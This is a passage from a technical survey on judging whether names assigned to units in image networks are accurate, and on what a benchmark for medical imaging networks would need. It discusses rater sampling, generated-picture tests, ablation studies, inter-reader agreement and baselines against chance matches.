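Asking people whether a name fits a unit's top-activating images measures only recall. It can expose a wrong name, such as "mass" for a unit whose strongest patches show no masses, but it can't show whether a name that fits is specific enough. "Breast tissue", for example, would fit nearly every patch that a mammogram unit responds to, and would fit the patches of every other unit in the layer equally well. The experts' names for DeepMiner's units were much more specific, but they too need testing on new patches.

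Oikarinen and colleagues connect this to an earlier puzzle in work on language models. Researchers had found units that seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection of text and quite a different meaning in another. The choice of text partly explained this, but Oikarinen and colleagues think relying on the strongest examples also contributed.

Studies of predictability don't require naming a unit's concept, but rare concepts are still a problem for them. Oikarinen and colleagues class the two-image task as a form of AUC, because a participant compares one image that activates the unit with one that doesn't. If ordinary images were as easy to judge as those in the task, a participant who picks the right image in 95% of pairs would still rank about 50 out of 1,000 ordinary images above the one that activates the unit.

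### Rating ordinary images at a reasonable cost

Correlation needs a concept label for every image, which is expensive if people provide the labels. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that labelling the whole ImageNet validation set for one unit and one name would cost about $600, with three raters per image. A small random sample would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no examples of it.

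Their solution is importance sampling, which favours informative images and then corrects for having done so. Let $\bar a_i$ be the unit's response to image $i$, and let $\bar s_i$ be an estimate by SigLIP, an image-text model, of whether the image shows the concept. Both are on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program picks image $i$ with a probability $q_i$ that is roughly proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar s_i|$, and people then judge the $n$ chosen images. With $\bar c_i$ for their standardised judgements and $N$ for the number of images in the full set, the estimated correlation is

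$$
\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i
$$

Importance sampling gives less weight to images that it picks more often than random sampling would, so an image 50 times as likely to be picked counts one fiftieth as much. Mixing top and random images without this correction distorts the score. Importance sampling needed about one thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for a similar error.

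Rater mistakes are the other difficulty. Workers on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a worker who goes through all 1,000 will wrongly report about 130 lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the votes with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1% and two "yes" votes, the probability is

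$$
\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^2}{0.01 \times 0.87^2 + 0.99 \times 0.13^2} \approx 0.31
$$

whereas a majority vote would treat the lizard as certain. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior worked better still and reduced the number of ratings needed to about a fifth. By the team's estimate, the two improvements together cut the cost of comparing five naming methods from $108,000 to $720.

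Linear Explanations scored highest in that comparison, but it also uses SigLIP to choose names for units, so a SigLIP prior might favour it. Replacing that prior with a fixed 1% reduced its lead over CLIP-Dissect on the vision transformer from 0.052 to 0.028, with a standard error of 0.016 to 0.018 on each method's average. On the ResNet-50, the lead was about 0.03 with either prior. Its first place is less certain than the overall averages suggest.

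A general image-text model such as SigLIP may work poorly on mammograms. The team also tried choosing images by the unit's response alone, which was less efficient than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling. That method would suit a medical network, with radiologists as the raters. With 90 images, two radiologists and ten seconds per answer, checking one name for one unit would take half an hour of radiologists' time.

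### Testing names on generated pictures

*CoSy* needs no raters, because it tests a name on pictures made from that name. An image generator draws the named concept, and the network processes these pictures along with a control set of ordinary photographs. The program then compares the unit's responses to the two sets using inverse AUC and a scaled version of mean activation difference:

$$
\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean response to generated pictures} - \text{mean response to controls}}{\text{standard deviation of responses to controls}}
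$$

If the means are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is 4.

The method assumes that networks respond to generated pictures much as they do to photographs. *CoSy* tested this on 50 output units from each of four ImageNet networks. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures of their class than to photographs of it, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the right class name and between 0.44 and 0.49 with randomly chosen names, which is about what guessing would give.

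The team then scored names for hidden units in six networks. CLIP-Dissect's average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT scored slightly higher on most of the networks, but it uses AUC to choose names from a dataset's labels, so this test favours it. MILAN ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. Some of its descriptions were abstract, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", and the team suspects that the image generator could not draw them properly. A low score can therefore result from a poor image even when the description is accurate.

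A name can also score highly when it is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to all cats and someone names it "black cat". Every generated picture shows a black cat, so the unit fires on all of them. Few control photographs show any cat, so the name scores almost as well as "cat" would. Testing randomly chosen names could not reveal this problem, because they are usually unrelated to the unit rather than slightly too narrow.

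Oikarinen and colleagues argue that any method of this kind has the same bias. The method counts every control photograph as an image without the concept, although some may show it, so labels are missing. The evaluation therefore needs a formula that missing labels barely affect, and such a formula can't penalise a name for being too specific. This may help explain why LINE's names did so well on *CoSy*, even though Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the names correlated only weakly with the units' responses to a set of images.

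*CoSy* calls healthcare an important next step. In a mammogram network, however, the label "amorphous calcification" could get an excellent score for a unit that responds to every kind of calcification. A fairer test would also check how many of the real mammograms that activate the unit show amorphous calcifications. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a similar combination, measuring precision with generated pictures and recall with human raters, then combining the two into an F1 score.

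### Selective units that seemed not to matter

All of these scores describe what makes a unit respond. To find out whether the network uses that response, researchers usually switch the unit off (ablation) and measure how much worse the network performs.

The best-known challenge to the study of single units came from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

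$$
\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}
$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average response to all other classes. If a unit averages 6 on ships and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is 0.5. A unit that responds only to ships has a selectivity of 1.

If a network relies mainly on its selective units, removing them should harm its performance more than removing other units. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers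 showed no relationship. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that relied less on single units tended to classify new images better. Among 200 networks with the same design and training data, the five most accurate on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five least accurate. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to removal and their units less selective. They concluded that selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how networks work.

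Their measure concerns selectivity for classes, though, rather than for concepts. A perfect wheel detector would respond to cars, buses, tractors and bicycles, so it would be only modestly selective for any one class. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not test selectivity for features of this kind and that their results may not extend to it. An experiment by Ukita (2018), described in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), gives some evidence that the results don't extend to such features. Removing units that respond selectively to line orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

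### Damage to particular classes

The other reply is that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from networks for scenes and objects and recorded accuracy for each class. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet scene network responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. The network distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, so a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

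Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, because the worst result among 365 classes will look bad even if removing the unit has no systematic effect. But chance should produce large gains as well as large losses, and the gains were slight. In the examples Zhou and colleagues show, the classes that suffered most also match what the unit responds to, which would be unlikely if the unit had no role in recognising them.

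Class selectivity did predict the largest loss in any one class, and so did concept IoU, network dissection's score, though less strongly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a unit aligned with a concept contributes to many classes, as a unit that detects wheels might. They also confirmed that removing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found. The two results are compatible because a unit can matter a great deal for one class, such as bedrooms, while hardly affecting average accuracy.

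Recognising a class usually depends on several units. Zhou and colleagues chose the units whose removal lowered accuracy on a class most and removed them one after another. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, found the same pattern in a VGG-16 scene network. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much each contributed to recognising a class. For this they used the training images, and they tested the effect of removing units on new ones, so the ranking could not simply exploit accidents in the test images. They measured how well the network could tell one class from all others, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the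 results were:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| none | 81.4% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% |

The top units for ski resorts detected things one would expect there, such as snow. Removing the top 20 lowered the accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When each of the 365 classes was tested without its own 20 most important units, the network's accuracy at recognising that class averaged 53.0%, so it recognised most scenes largely through a small group of units.

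### What ablation can't settle

*Selectivity considered harmful* points out that studies that remove one unit at a time can mislead because units can be redundant. It also cites an experiment in which selective units seemed unimportant when researchers removed them one at a time, but seemed to help the network when researchers removed several together.

How units are removed also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues set the units to zero, and found that fixing them at their average response instead did more damage. Neither method is obviously right, since zero may be an unusual value for a unit that is almost always active.

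Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop such units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. This is a good reason not to treat selective units as a sign of a good network. But it doesn't contradict the bedroom result, because a network that could have worked without a bed unit may still rely on the one it has.

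Anyone checking a hospital's network needs to know whether that particular network relies on the unit. If the network only classifies mammograms as benign or suspicious, even accuracy by class may hide the damage from removing a unit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test mammograms show calcifications, and removing a unit makes the network wrong on ten more of them. Its accuracy falls by 20 points on those 50 mammograms but by only one point overall. To detect this, researchers would have to report accuracy separately for each type of finding, such as calcifications, even though the network never outputs the finding.

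Estimates of influence like DeepMiner's can help researchers decide which units to remove, but they can't replace the removal itself.

### Which score supports which claim

Each of the following claims needs its own evidence, and a good score for one is weak evidence for the next.

| Claim about a unit | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The name fits its strongest responses | People accept the name for top-activating images they have not seen before | A name chosen from those same images |
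| The name describes when it fires | High correlation, AUPRC, F1 or IoU on representative images with reliable labels | Recall, AUC or generated pictures alone |
| People can predict its responses | Accuracy on new images, compared with accuracy without references | A high IoU or a convincing name |
| The network uses it to recognise a finding | Removing it harms that finding more than removing similar units does | Selectivity, IoU or estimated influence |

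Experts named 45 of the 60 units in DeepMiner, but they based the names on the same patches they were judging, so by this standard the result gives only limited support to the first claim. Mu and Andreas's higher IoUs concern the second claim, but only for the top 0.5% of each unit's values.

Zafeiriou and colleagues provide the best medical evidence for the last claim. They removed named features from a model that grades prostate cancer, although they removed them in groups rather than one at a time. Their evidence that the names are accurate is less complete because it relies on AUC. If cribriform glands are rare, a feature that also responds to several other abnormal patterns could have about the same AUC as one that responds only to cribriform glands. Precision and recall, measured at the hospital's actual rate of cribriform glands, would show whether the name is too narrow.

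## What a benchmark for specialised networks would need

Each of the medical studies so far has a strength the others lack. DeepMiner involved experts but had no controls. Wesp and colleagues compared their network with an untrained one, though without experts. Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly every feature, but used language models that named the features without access to the X-rays. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of images, labels and tests that any team can run on its own network, could combine these strengths. Much of the material already exists, mostly in collections that researchers built for other purposes.

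### A vocabulary that covers more than disease

Dermatology is a good place to start because it has a standard language for describing skin. For *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists consulted a textbook and chose 48 terms before they looked at the images. The terms, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer", describe how a patch of skin looks rather than which disease it has. This suits the study of units, because a unit may respond to crusted skin whatever the cause. Two earlier collections had only seven terms each, all chosen to help identify melanoma.

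A benchmark needs terms for pen marks, rulers and hair because networks can learn to use them as shortcuts, but SkinCon's list has none. Daneshjou and colleagues cite a study of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in which the condition was more likely to be missed on X-rays without a chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat the condition, so it appears only after diagnosis.

Suppose 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax, 80 of them with a chest drain, and another ten show a drain but no pneumothorax. If a unit fires only on the 90 images with drains, its IoU with "pneumothorax", counted per image, is 80/110, or 0.73. A concept list without "chest drain" would therefore make a drain detector look like a good pneumothorax detector. If the list included "chest drain", the unit's IoU for that term would be 1.

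Chest X-ray vocabularies differ in whether they include medical devices. The 19 concepts in *RadPRISM* (2026), designed by two radiologists, cover organs, diseases and support devices such as tubes. The 17 concepts in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) cover healthy lungs and five groups of disease, but no devices. For mammograms, the 763 terms in Mammo-CLIP Dissect would be a good starting point, but radiologists would need to remove terms for things a mammogram can't show and add more for markers and other artefacts.

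### Several readers for every image

A single dermatologist labelled all of SkinCon's images, 3,230 from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). A second dermatologist checked the labels on 323 images and agreed with 97.6% of them. When two others labelled 956 images without seeing the existing labels, agreement was 94%. The lower figure is the better guide to the labels' reliability, since people tend to accept a label that is already there.

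Even 94% is hard to interpret, because most concepts are absent from most images. The images from Fitzpatrick 17k have about three of the 48 concepts each. If the figure counts unticked boxes as well as ticked ones, someone who ticked nothing would agree with about 94% of the labels on these images. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the readers' answers were unrelated. If two readers each mark a concept as present in 5% of images, $p_e$ is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905. Agreement of 94% then gives a kappa of only 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

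Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, use a version of kappa to measure how well readers agreed on each finding. They collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.78 for support devices, but only 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for "pleural other", a mixed category for changes in the lining of the lungs. They attribute the low agreement more to unclear definitions than to rarity, since fractures were also rare but reached 0.70. A unit may therefore match "pneumonia" poorly because the label is unreliable, so a benchmark should report the readers' agreement next to each concept's score.

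Annotators disagree more about more detailed concepts. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2024), three pathologists outlined patterns in each of 1,015 images of prostate tissue. When the labels were grouped into the three broad Gleason patterns, 97.5% of the tissue pixels had a clear majority label. The share fell to 86.4% for more specific features, such as poorly formed glands, and to 67.8% for the most detailed descriptions. A benchmark with labels at several levels of detail could match a unit to "calcification" even if the evidence doesn't support a particular type.

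| Collection | Images | Concepts | Readers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkinCon*, Daneshjou and colleagues | 3,886 | 48 | one dermatologist, partly checked by others | 94%, not corrected for chance |
| *CheXthought*, Sharma and colleagues | 50,312 | 59 findings, grouped into 14 | 501 radiologists and trainees | kappa from 0.23 to 0.92 |
| Prostate tissue, Mittmann and colleagues | 1,015 | three levels of detail | three pathologists per image | majority label for 68–98% of tissue pixels |

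Taking a majority vote would hide much of this disagreement. For four of the features in the prostate images, including comedonecrosis, only one pathologist had marked 88–95% of the marked pixels, so a majority vote would erase almost all of them. Mittmann and colleagues instead trained their network on soft labels, which record the share of pathologists who chose each option. A benchmark could use soft labels with a graded version of IoU:

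$$
\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \min(M_i, L_i)}{\sum_i \max(M_i, L_i)}
$$

$M_i$ is 1 where the unit fires and 0 elsewhere, and $L_i$ is the share of readers who marked pixel $i$. Suppose one of three readers outlines 600 pixels and a unit's mask covers exactly those pixels. The numerator is 200 and the denominator is 600, so the score is 0.33. No mask could score higher on this image, so researchers should also report how well each reader's outline matches those of the others.

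A benchmark could use outlines for a few findings with clear borders, and whole-image labels like SkinCon's for the rest. This would account for the size limit on IoU and for findings that have no outline, such as breast density. Small datasets with both kinds of label exist. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes one, BrEaST, which has 256 breast ultrasound images with lesion outlines and BI-RADS descriptions.

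### Measurements instead of yes or no

Some concepts are quantities. A pathologist may care how large the cell nuclei are, and an eye doctor may care how much the blood vessels curve. Regression concept vectors test whether a layer's responses contain such a measurement. *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) developed them further for medical images.

The researcher measures the concept $c(x)$ on a set of images, at least about 30, and records the layer's responses to the same images. Each activation map is reduced to its average or maximum, which gives a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ with one entry per unit. Linear regression then finds the weights **v** that best predict the measurement:

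$$
c(x) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \phi(x) + \text{error}
$$

The weights form the regression concept vector, which points in the direction along which the measurement increases most. The quality of the prediction is

$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (c(x) - \hat c(x))^2}{\sum_x (c(x) - \bar c)^2}
$$

where $\hat c(x)$ is the predicted value and $\bar c$ the average. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

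For a network that detects breast tumours in tissue images, Graziani and colleagues obtained an $R^2$ of up to 0.60 for the area of the nuclei. For a network that grades an eye disease in premature babies, the $R^2$ for average vessel width reached 0.80. Reassuringly, the method does not give every measurement a high $R^2$. The elongation of the nuclei had a low $R^2$ in repeated tests, and in an experiment with handwritten digits, replacing real measurements with random values gave an $R^2$ of zero or below.

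A regression concept vector usually uses every unit in the layer. To score one unit, a researcher can run the same regression with that unit alone. Suppose dense tissue fills 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the breast in four mammograms, and a unit's average responses are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The $R^2$ is 0.98, so the unit's response follows density closely, a relationship that no outline or yes-or-no label could have shown.

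A regression on many units can fit a measurement partly by chance. In the first layer of the tumour network, with 64 units and 300 images, the $R^2$ for nuclear area was 0.34, but a standard correction for the number of units reduced it to 0.16. A benchmark should therefore calculate $R^2$ on images not used to fit the regression.

Some medical concepts have no associated measurement. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues decided against regression concept vectors in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) because the features of skin lesions are hard to quantify. The share of readers who mark a concept as present could substitute for a measurement, though it reflects how obvious the feature is as well as how severe it is.

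### Labels from reports and from MONET

Hospitals already hold millions of radiology reports that describe images. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design*, a radiologist supplied a list of phrases once, and a program searched the reports for them, ignoring negative mentions such as "no effusion". *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) used the same approach to label 40,083 X-rays with 11 concepts. *RadPRISM* used a language model instead of fixed phrases, and its labels had a median F1 of 0.89 against human consensus.

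That F1 measures how well the labels match the reports, which may differ from what another radiologist sees in the image. Sharma and colleagues compared new readings with the original reports and found that the new readers identified 82.5% of the reported pleural effusions but only 55.4% of the reported pneumothoraces. The readers agreed almost perfectly with one another about pneumothorax, so perhaps the original radiologists had other images or information. Reports also leave out what is normal and obvious, such as the pectoral muscle.

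MONET (Medical Concept Retriever) can label an image without an accompanying report. It is an image-text model like CLIP, trained on 105,550 dermatology images and their descriptions from medical articles and textbooks. It compares a new image with a phrase such as "ulcer" and returns a score for how strongly the concept is present.

MONET's developers tested these scores against SkinCon's labels for the 21 concepts with at least 30 examples. MONET's average AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for both ordinary CLIP and a network trained directly on SkinCon's labels. MONET's AUC exceeded 0.7 for 19 concepts, CLIP's for 9 and the trained network's for 11. MONET can also find purple pen marks, stickers and hair, which SkinCon's vocabulary lacks.

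An AUC of 0.766 is still too low for labels that nobody checks. Suppose the scores for images with and without a concept follow two bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that catches half the images with the concept will flag about 15% of those without it. If 2% of images show the concept, only about 6% of the flagged images will show it. MONET would be more useful for choosing which images dermatologists should label. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to choose images in their importance sampling of everyday photographs.

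### Units whose meaning is already known

A scoring method should pass a test on units with known meanings before anyone applies it to hidden units. Oikarinen and colleagues tested scoring formulas on output units, but in vision networks that classified everyday objects, scenes and birds. A chest X-ray network has few outputs, so a medical benchmark would need more units with known meanings.

Concept bottleneck models can supply units whose meanings are known. These networks first predict a set of named concepts, then make a diagnosis from those predictions, so each unit in the concept layer is trained on labels for one concept. A researcher could train such a layer on 11 X-ray findings, check that each unit detects its finding in new images, and then test whether the scoring method recovers the names.

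The same layer allows two harder tests. The researcher can remove "effusion" from the concept set and see whether the method leaves the effusion unit unmatched or gives it a wrong name. They can also sum the responses of the effusion unit and a device unit to create a polysemantic unit, for which neither name alone should get a high score. Failing these tests would be a good reason not to use a method, but passing would not guarantee that it works on ordinary hidden units, which are probably less tidy.

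### Baselines for luck and simple cues

A unit's score also needs comparing with what meaningless units achieve. Three baselines catch different problems:

| Baseline | What a high score on it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | Simple cues such as brightness are enough for a match |
| The trained layer after a random rotation | Single units match no better than arbitrary mixtures |
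| The trained network with shuffled labels | Many matches come from searching a long list |

The third is easy to underestimate. If each wrong concept has a 1% chance of passing the cutoff by luck, and the chances are independent, a search through 48 concepts produces at least one false match for

$$
1 - 0.99^{48} \approx 0.38
$$

of the units. Shuffling should move each image's whole set of labels to another image, so that common concepts remain common and findings that occur together stay together. The program must then repeat the entire search and keep the best match for each unit, exactly as it did with the real labels.

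Lucieri and colleagues used a related control for directions in a skin lesion network. They trained 50 directions on randomly assigned labels and compared these directions' estimated influence on the diagnosis with that of directions for real concepts. *SkinCon* and *CheXthought* would both allow the full shuffled search, but nobody appears to have run it on single units of a medical network.

Together, the baselines and the known units can correct a layer's overall score. Let $s$ be the share of units that match a listed concept, $f$ the share that match in a baseline, and $h$ the share of known units that the method names correctly. The estimated true share is

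$$
\frac{s - f}{h - f}
$$

If 40% of units match, 10% match in the baseline and the method finds 80% of the known answers, the estimated share of interpretable units is (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 43%. This estimate would be too low if hidden units were harder to match than the known ones, which seems likely.

### Which units and which images

The experts should see a random sample of units. If they understood 70 out of 100 random units, the share for the whole layer would probably lie between 61% and 79%. DeepMiner's 60 influential units and the 100 highest-scoring features that Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma describe don't allow such an estimate, because they weren't chosen at random. Experts should still examine influential units, since an error in them is more likely to affect a patient, but researchers should report those results separately. They should also report how many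 units they left out for hardly ever firing.

At least some of the images should come from hospitals that contributed nothing to the network's training. Suppose one hospital prints a label on every X-ray taken at the bedside, where the sickest patients are imaged. A unit that responds to the label would match several serious findings there. At a hospital that prints no such label, the unit would not respond and the match would disappear. Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their features generalise across institutions and patient populations.

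A second source of images helps only if it includes the same concepts. SkinCon has 103 images of pustules from Fitzpatrick 17k but none from DDI, so nobody could use DDI to check a pustule unit. However, DDI has similar numbers of images for light, medium and dark skin (208, 241 and 207), which would help test whether a unit for redness also works on dark skin. Each patient's images should be used either for naming units or for testing those names, but not both, because a unit could otherwise appear to detect a finding when it only responds to features of that patient.

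### Three groups instead of one percentage

Most studies divide units into those that match a concept and those that don't. The second group mixes units that an expert would understand at once with units that nobody understands. A benchmark should keep them apart. Take an illustrative layer of 100 units:

| Group | Units | Interpretable by the list? | Interpretable by experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
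| Matches a listed concept | 30 | yes | yes |
| Understood by experts but not listed | 40 | no | yes |
| Not understood | 30 | no | no |
| **Share rated interpretable** | | **30%** | **70%** |

Both percentages are correct, but the 30% includes only units that match a concept on one particular list, while the 70% also includes units whose behaviour experts can describe and predict. Another layer could also score 30% on the list without having any of these additional units. A better list would raise the first layer's score considerably but leave the second layer's unchanged.

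A benchmark would also need to break down the middle group by what its units respond to. Perhaps 20 of the 40 units respond to normal anatomy, ten to findings missing from the list, and ten to scanner labels and other artefacts. The last ten are easy to understand but may indicate a problem with the network, so a high share of interpretable units does not show that a network is good.

A unit should be placed in the middle group only if it passes a test involving two experts. One expert could look at the unit's images and describe what it responds to, and the second could use that description to pick the image in each new pair that the unit responds to more strongly. The two images in a pair should be similar in other respects, such as breast density. If passing requires 15 correct answers out of 20, someone who guesses has a 2% chance of passing a unit, so guessing would let through one or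 two of the 70 units without a listed match.

Testing predictions is safer than checking whether two experts use the same words. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), pathologists each picked the five most significant concepts for the same tissue patches. On average, two pathologists shared only two or three of their five choices. They may all have understood the tissue but emphasised different things.

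The benchmark should also let experts say that they don't know. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists labelled real tissue images and images generated from a network, and could mark any of them as uncertain. Some of the analyses treated "uncertain" as a separate category. Without that option, an expert may offer a vague name such as "abnormal tissue", which would put a unit nobody understands in the middle group.

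The same test should apply to the 30 listed matches. If experts can't use the name "consolidation" to predict when a unit fires, the match is only nominal. The researchers should report how many such cases they found, so that readers can judge how far to trust the list without experts.

### Expert time and patient privacy

Three radiologists could label 1,000 images in a total of 100 hours if each spent two minutes per image. Other teams could then reuse the labels for any network that reads the same kind of image. The usual objection is that experts are too busy. The readings in *CheXthought* took 6.9 minutes on average, or about 11,900 hours for all 103,592, but the readers were explaining their reasoning aloud, which takes longer than ticking boxes.

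The tests on units have to be repeated for each network, but they take less time. At ten seconds per answer, 20 pairs for each of 70 units would take one expert about four hours, plus the time needed to write the descriptions. A hospital that is about to rely on a network could spare that time, but a researcher comparing hundreds of networks probably could not. That researcher could use the list alone and have experts check a few networks to see how much the list misses.

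Patient privacy is harder to reconcile with an open benchmark. Daneshjou and colleagues used images that were already public and so did not seek an ethics review. The eye images that Graziani and colleagues used came from a private collection, so other teams can't easily repeat that experiment. A hospital could run the benchmark on its own computers and publish only the scores. But a reader who doubts that a unit detects calcifications needs to see its top-activating images, which the hospital can't share. A reasonable compromise would be to use public images for the main test and private ones for confirmation.

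### New findings and combinations of units

A more fundamental objection is that a clinical vocabulary contains only what clinicians already know. A unit might detect an early sign of disease that has no name, and it would then match no term on any list. The prediction test can help, because experts may learn to recognise the pattern and describe it in their own words. If they can't, the unit falls into the third group, along with units that respond to nothing coherent. Removing each unit in this group and measuring the effect on diagnosis would show which ones are worth studying further.

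Once experts have described a new pattern, it should go on the list. Graziani and colleagues recommend that experts keep suggesting concepts as the analysis proceeds. This would make a benchmark unfair if the experts had studied only network A, because the new words would suit A's units and raise its score relative to network B's. The organisers would need to freeze the list for each edition, collect suggestions based on several networks, and score every network again when the list changes.

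Other researchers, including Freiesleben, doubt that single units are the right thing to score. A benchmark can be built without settling this, because the same images and labels work for anything that gives one number per image. It could score a layer's units, its sparse-autoencoder features and directions fitted to each concept, all against the same baselines. The shuffled labels matter particularly for sparse autoencoders, which add thousands of features that could each match a concept by chance.

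Regression concept vectors would let a benchmark compare the best single unit with the whole layer. If a linear combination of all the layer's units predicts the area of the nuclei with an $R^2$ of 0.60 and the best unit alone reaches 0.55, that unit carries most of the linearly recoverable information about area. If the best unit reaches only 0.10, the layer still contains that information but spreads it over many units.
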